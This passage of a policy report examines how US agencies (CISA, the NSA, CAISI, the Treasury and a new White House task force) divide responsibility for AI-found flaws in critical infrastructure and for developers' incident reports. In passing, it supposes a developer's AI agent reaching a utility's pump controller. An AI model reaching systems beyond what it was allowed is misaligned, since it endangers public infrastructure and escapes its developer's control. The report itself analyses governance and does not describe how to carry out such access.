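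The better rule would treat the incident and the failure to report it properly as separate matters. A developer that reports within the deadline should face a smaller penalty or none for the incident, but should still have to repair the damage and fix its safeguards. The penalty for late or incomplete reporting should be much larger than it is now. California's law sets a maximum of $1 million per violation, about what OpenAI says it spends on its review in two days.

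Most of the delay in notifying Services Australia came before OpenAI discovered the breach, and a reporting deadline that runs from discovery would not have shortened that part. Even if OpenAI had given notice within 72 hours of recording the breach, the notice could have arrived as late as 57 days after the event. A duty to report therefore works well only alongside a duty to monitor, like the one OpenAI has proposed for California. The 48-hour notice to New South Wales suggests that real-time monitoring can remove most of the delay.

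Someone also has to receive the notice. Services Australia has a round-the-clock cybersecurity team, yet its staff took a day and a half to open the email. A waterworks with one technician may have no contact for such reports, and the developer may know only the internet address of the pump controller its agent reached. A developer in this position should also notify CISA, which can use its subpoena power to identify the owner.

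## The White House task force and the place of CISA

A developer whose agent has reached a pump controller has good reason to call CISA, but might reasonably wonder whether CISA is still in charge. The Treasury manages the clearinghouse for flaws that AI finds, the NSA decides which models count as covered, and CAISI tests models for the Commerce Department. On 4 October 2026, President Trump added a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies and infrastructure providers. CISA had no visible place in the plan, although it already does much of the work with operators.

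### A task force with 120 days

The task force's name uses "super intelligence" because Trump prefers that term to "artificial intelligence". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former head of the Securities and Exchange Commission, chairs the group. His vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Kupor was previously a managing partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, according to Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*. The members include the vice president and the secretaries of defense and the Treasury. The group has plenty of experience in finance, technology and defense, but none of its four leaders runs an agency that deals with water or power companies every day.

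The task force has little power of its own and cannot order a developer to report a flaw or a utility to fix one. Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, citing a Wall Street Journal account of the charter, reports that the group will review AI risks and the existing ways of reporting hacks to the government, then recommend improvements that agencies can make under their present powers. It will leave industry to manage most of the risk. But the group's members can give orders in their own departments, so its recommendations could still have some effect.

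The charter took effect on 15 October, so the final report is due by about 12 February 2027. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that at its first meeting the task force asked the president's council of science and technology advisers to evaluate AI risk in three areas, including cybersecurity and critical infrastructure. David Sacks co-chairs that council and is an outside participant in the task force. He reportedly helped stop the first signing of Executive Order 14409 in May, so the council seems unlikely to recommend strict rules.

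The task force will look at energy, finance, transport, agriculture, emergency services and the water supply. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the charter also raises the question of whether AI laboratories should be legally required to tell the government about hacks, security breaches and attempts to get around their safeguards. Such a requirement could have covered the Medicare breach, depending on its wording. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that the initiative lacked a lasting strategy with authority from Congress.

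Most of the group's public activity so far has concerned developers. In October it told AI laboratories to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). On 3 December officials met the six technology companies that had signed the White House's voluntary accord on AI. CNA reported that the companies agreed to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027 and to aim for a board committee to review their compliance by the same date.

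The task force paid more attention to operators on 12 November. According to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, members discussed how infrastructure companies could disclose flaws and attacks without fear of legal consequences, and also considered national standards for developers' incident reports. The 2015 information-sharing law already provides part of what they want, but it expires on 11 December, two months before the task force must report.

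The Biden administration took a different approach, putting AI developers and infrastructure operators on the same advisory board. The Department of Homeland Security named the board in April 2024, and its members included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, Delta Air Lines and Occidental Petroleum, according to Rappler's *US Homeland Security names AI safety, security advisory board*. Small utilities had no obvious representative on it either.

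### The November shake-up

The White House removed Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, on 19 November. He had helped lead the response to Claude Mythos and carried out the June executive order, so developers lost one of their main contacts. *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*, a Wall Street Journal story published by Hindustan Times, links his departure to a series of outages at banks, airlines and federal agencies, which it attributes to patches for flaws that AI had found. If that is right, rushed patching has itself become a danger to essential services.

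Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, succeeded him in an acting capacity, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Kirsten Davies Tapped as Acting White House Cyber Director*. Six days later, Townhall's *How the White House Is Leveling Up Cybersecurity Efforts* (2026) reported that Clayton was filling in. Davies probably has the job, since the defense secretary publicly congratulated her on it. But if reporters disagree about who holds the post, a developer's security team may not know whom to call either.

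On 25 November the White House announced that it would move its cyber policy and operations teams under the National Security Council and the Homeland Security Council. The cyber director's office will join the new structure, but the announcement gave no completion date, according to EdexLive's *White House plans cyber overhaul, expands hiring*. A single structure could settle who leads, and the present confusion is a good argument for trying it, but placing the office under two councils could weaken it. Congress created the office in 2021 to give the president one principal adviser on cybersecurity. The *2025 Annual Report on Implementation* (2025) from CSC 2.0, a group that follows up the work of a congressional commission on cybersecurity, recommends first that the office get stronger powers.

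### CISA's missing seat

The day after Trump's announcement, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) described CISA as "nowhere to be seen" in the project. Four weeks later, *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reported that public discussion of the task force still left the agency out. Experts warned in the second article that without CISA, the task force could struggle to work with operators.

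The concern is mainly about working relationships. CISA has advisers in ten regional offices. A utility manager who has used the agency's free scans may know the local adviser by name but is much less likely to know anyone who works for the director of national intelligence.

CISA may be more involved than it appears. The task force is supposed to coordinate with Homeland Security, and CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, said in June that the agency was ready to take a leading role in carrying out the executive order, Cybersecurity Dive reported. The White House also included CISA in its November announcement. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston described a "whole-of-government approach", and the accompanying release promised CISA more staff. That answers the complaint that the administration has abandoned CISA, but it leaves the agency's role in the task force unclear.

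CISA's relationships with companies have also suffered. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) cites an industry source who said staff cuts and doubts about the agency's future had made it harder for companies to know whom to share threat intelligence with. Montgomery (2026) told a House subcommittee in April that the administration had closed some channels for working with companies. He also blamed Congress, where unrelated partisan disputes had blocked important cybersecurity laws.

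### Staff, money and leadership

Most of the dated figures below come from IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left*. The June hiring plan comes from MeriTalk's *CISA Begins Hiring Push for 329 Employees*, and the count from the November hearing from MeriTalk's *White House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push*.

| Date | CISA's workforce |
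|---|---|
| By June 2025 | About 1,000 people have left, nearly a third of the staff |
| Budget proposal for 2026 | The White House asks to cut posts from 3,732 to 2,649 |
| June 2026 | CISA starts hiring for 329 posts; the homeland security secretary says it probably needs about 600 more people, which could take a year |
| September 2026 | About 250 prospective recruits are waiting for security clearance |
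| 19 November 2026 | Nearly 1,000 fewer employees than in January 2025 |
| 25 November 2026 | The White House reports more than 200 additions and expects more than 400 others in the coming months |

If the figure of 1,000 already accounts for the 200 new people, another 400 would still leave CISA about 600 short of its size in January 2025. Headcount also understates the loss, because virtually all senior officials had left, according to an internal memo in 2025, and so had many of the agency's experts on AI security. Andersen has said that he cares more about having the right people in the right roles than about reaching a particular number. That makes sense for an agency that needs new skills, but experienced people are the hardest to replace.

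The administration instead proposes to cut CISA's budget. By September 2025 CISA had already lost almost $500 million in funding, according to SC Media's *CISA unimpeded by recent cuts, official says*, and the Brennan Center noted that the White House's latest proposal would cut another $700 million. Congress may refuse, but it is hard to see how CISA could pay for hundreds of new employees after a cut of that size.

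CISA has also had no Senate-confirmed director since Trump returned to office in January 2025. Andersen has been acting director since February 2026. On 19 November, senators questioned Trump's nominee, Michael LoSapio of the software company Palantir, about the proposed budget and staff cuts. His nomination is one of several facing obstacles.

The agency has not reduced its ambitions to match. In October it published a strategy that commits it to leading national cyber defence and removing intruders from infrastructure before they do damage. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Issues 2030 Strategy to Bolster National Cyber Defense* reports that an implementation plan is due within 180 days, by about April 2027.

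### What each agency could do well

Protecting infrastructure from AI-enabled attacks requires judging what a model can do, receiving a developer's findings in confidence, and getting operators to act on them. The four obvious candidates for this work are each good at part of it.

The NSA is best able to judge a model's skill at cyberattacks because it can compare the model's methods with classified cases. Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New 'Super Intelligence Force' On AI* cites a Washington Post report that intelligence agencies have sought a larger role in evaluating models, and they may get it with Clayton as chair. But the NSA would be a poor main contact for operators, because technicians without security clearances cannot read classified warnings. Developers may also distrust the agency's intelligence mission.

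The Treasury has close ties to banks but not to water utilities or power companies. It manages Gold Eagle reasonably well when a flaw is in software that every sector uses, but it has no experience with flaws in pump controllers.

CAISI is the natural technical contact for developers because its staff can interpret test results and debate them with the engineers who built the model. But it has no field staff and no established service for warning operators, so it has to send them any urgent information through another agency.

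CISA can reach every sector and already coordinates the disclosure of flaws in industrial equipment. But it depends on others for information about unreleased models, as its late access to Mythos suggests.

It would probably be best to leave testing to the NSA and CAISI and put CISA in charge of anything operators have to act on, which the Treasury and the Energy Department would then pass on to their own sectors. Britain divides the work between UK AISI and the NCSC in much the same way. CISA lacks the staff, but any other agency would also need new staff and would have to build relationships with thousands of small operators from scratch. The homeland security secretary thought refilling CISA's ranks could take a year, and winning the trust of that many operators would surely take longer.

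### A flaw in grid software

Suppose that on a Monday an AI developer's unreleased model finds a flaw in a program that electric utilities use to open and close circuit breakers remotely. The flaw lets anyone who can reach the program over a network send it commands. The developer tells the program's maker the same day, and the maker needs two weeks to write a patch.

Until then, utilities need a warning to block outside access to the program. The developer has to decide which part of the government to tell. Under CISA's guidance, flaws found by AI go to Gold Eagle. The NSA and CAISI may both be testing the model that found this one, and the Energy Department is responsible for the power sector. A task force set up in October also coordinates with AI companies and operators. The timings below are invented.

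| Step | Roles settled beforehand | Roles unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Developer tells the maker | Monday | Monday |
| Developer's lawyers approve a report to the government | Monday | Wednesday |
| Government confirms the danger | Tuesday | Friday, after two agencies have checked separately |
| Agencies agree who may see the details and who will send the warning | Already agreed | Following Tuesday |
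| Utilities receive the warning | Wednesday | Following Wednesday |
| Maker publishes the patch | Two weeks after discovery | Two weeks after discovery |

In this example, unclear roles leave the utilities with five days of protection before the patch instead of twelve. The patch arrives no later, because the developer told the maker directly. If the developer had waited for the government to choose a lead agency before telling anyone, the patch would have been delayed too.

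A week's delay is plausible. News of the Medicare breach took nine days to get from Services Australia's inbox to the national cyber security coordinator, even though both are part of the same government and there was no reason to withhold it. A well-connected official can make up for a lot of bad organisation with a few telephone calls, so clear roles matter most when that official is on holiday or, like Cairncross, has just lost his job.

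Utilities also need help installing the patch safely. A rushed update that stops a control room from operating its breakers could cause the power cut it was meant to prevent. The Energy Department and CISA know the sector well enough to advise on the order in which to update systems, but the developer probably does not.

### Four House bills and a working group

In November, House Republicans introduced four bills on AI and cybersecurity, which ExecutiveGov summarises. Three of them would add to CISA's responsibilities or expertise in ways that affect infrastructure.

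The ROOT CAUSE Act, from Morgan Luttrell of Texas, would create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside CISA. The board would establish the causes of major incidents, including attacks that involve AI, and recommend how to prevent a repeat. A majority of its members would have to approve each investigation, and the board would publish its criteria for choosing cases. It could not make or enforce rules, and nobody would face civil or criminal liability on the basis of its findings. That protection should make companies more willing to share information. But unless the board can demand a developer's records, it will depend on the same voluntary disclosure that was so slow in 2026.

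The BRIDGE AI Act, from Vince Fong of California, would address CISA's shortage of expertise through a pilot programme to bring in AI specialists from national laboratories, federally funded research centres, universities and private companies. This could be faster than ordinary hiring. But the pilot would need clear rules on ties to AI companies, and officials willing to follow them. CAISI's new director reportedly lost his job over such ties.

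The SECURE IT Act, from Andy Ogles of Tennessee, would write into law Homeland Security's existing responsibility for the information technology sector and have the department carry it out through CISA. The remaining bill, Matt Van Epps's AI INSIGHT Act, deals with AI agents on federal civilian systems, so it would do little for outside operators.

None of the bills would settle which agency leads on AI and infrastructure as a whole. They also came late, and any that have not passed by January, when Democrats take control of Congress, will lapse. The proposed investigations board has the best chance of surviving because Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, is a co-sponsor.

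CISA has been trying to build its own connections with operators. In May Andersen announced plans for a homeland defence working group that would identify the most critical operators, look for adversaries already inside their networks, and draw up "joint action plans" with those operators, MeriTalk reported. He stressed recovering quickly over preventing every attack, which is realistic for a utility that cannot patch its oldest equipment, because its staff can still practise running the pumps by hand.

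The group was already active by the end of the month, though with a narrower purpose. According to *CISA, Army Partner to Strengthen Defense Critical Infrastructure Cyber Resilience* (Jamison, 2026), the group worked with the Army to protect the infrastructure that military bases rely on, and officials met local leaders at Fort Bragg in North Carolina. A power company that supplies a large base stands to benefit from this work, but a waterworks far from any base would benefit only if the lessons reached it some other way. Other ways to share such lessons have been slow to appear. In February, for instance, Andersen had no completion date for the planned information-sharing centre on AI threats, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026).

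### Should AI be a sector of its own?

In a more ambitious proposal, the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation argued in August that AI should become the seventeenth critical infrastructure sector, with CISA as its lead agency. The sector would include frontier models, the data centres and chips they run on, and the platforms that deliver them to customers, according to *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026).

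In their proposal, Terrence Kelly and Jessica Maksimov argue that other sectors increasingly depend on a handful of models, so one attack on an AI company could disrupt several sectors at once. The danger is partly physical, since Iranian drones have already struck Amazon data centres. Designation would give AI companies federal threat intelligence and help after an incident, often for free. Maksimov thinks CISA should lead because it already manages eight sectors and is used to handling problems that affect more than one.

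Matt Hayden, a former assistant secretary of homeland security, agreed that frontier models will probably count as critical infrastructure one day, but thought that existing sectors such as information technology might be enough. In that case, the SECURE IT Act could bring some of the same benefits without a new sector. He also pointed out that the space and cloud computing industries have made similar claims, and predicted that agencies would fight over which of them should lead. Such a fight is very likely, given how many agencies already have a share of AI security.

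Designation would also be of limited help to other operators. It would protect AI companies as possible victims, whereas a waterworks is more worried about what attackers, or a developer's own agents, do with the models. A permanent forum with a named lead agency would make it easier for developers to pass on warnings, but designation alone would not require them to. Free federal services also take staff time, and CISA would be taking on some of the richest companies in the world as clients while still about 1,000 people short. Small utilities, which cannot buy the same help elsewhere, could wait longer for it.
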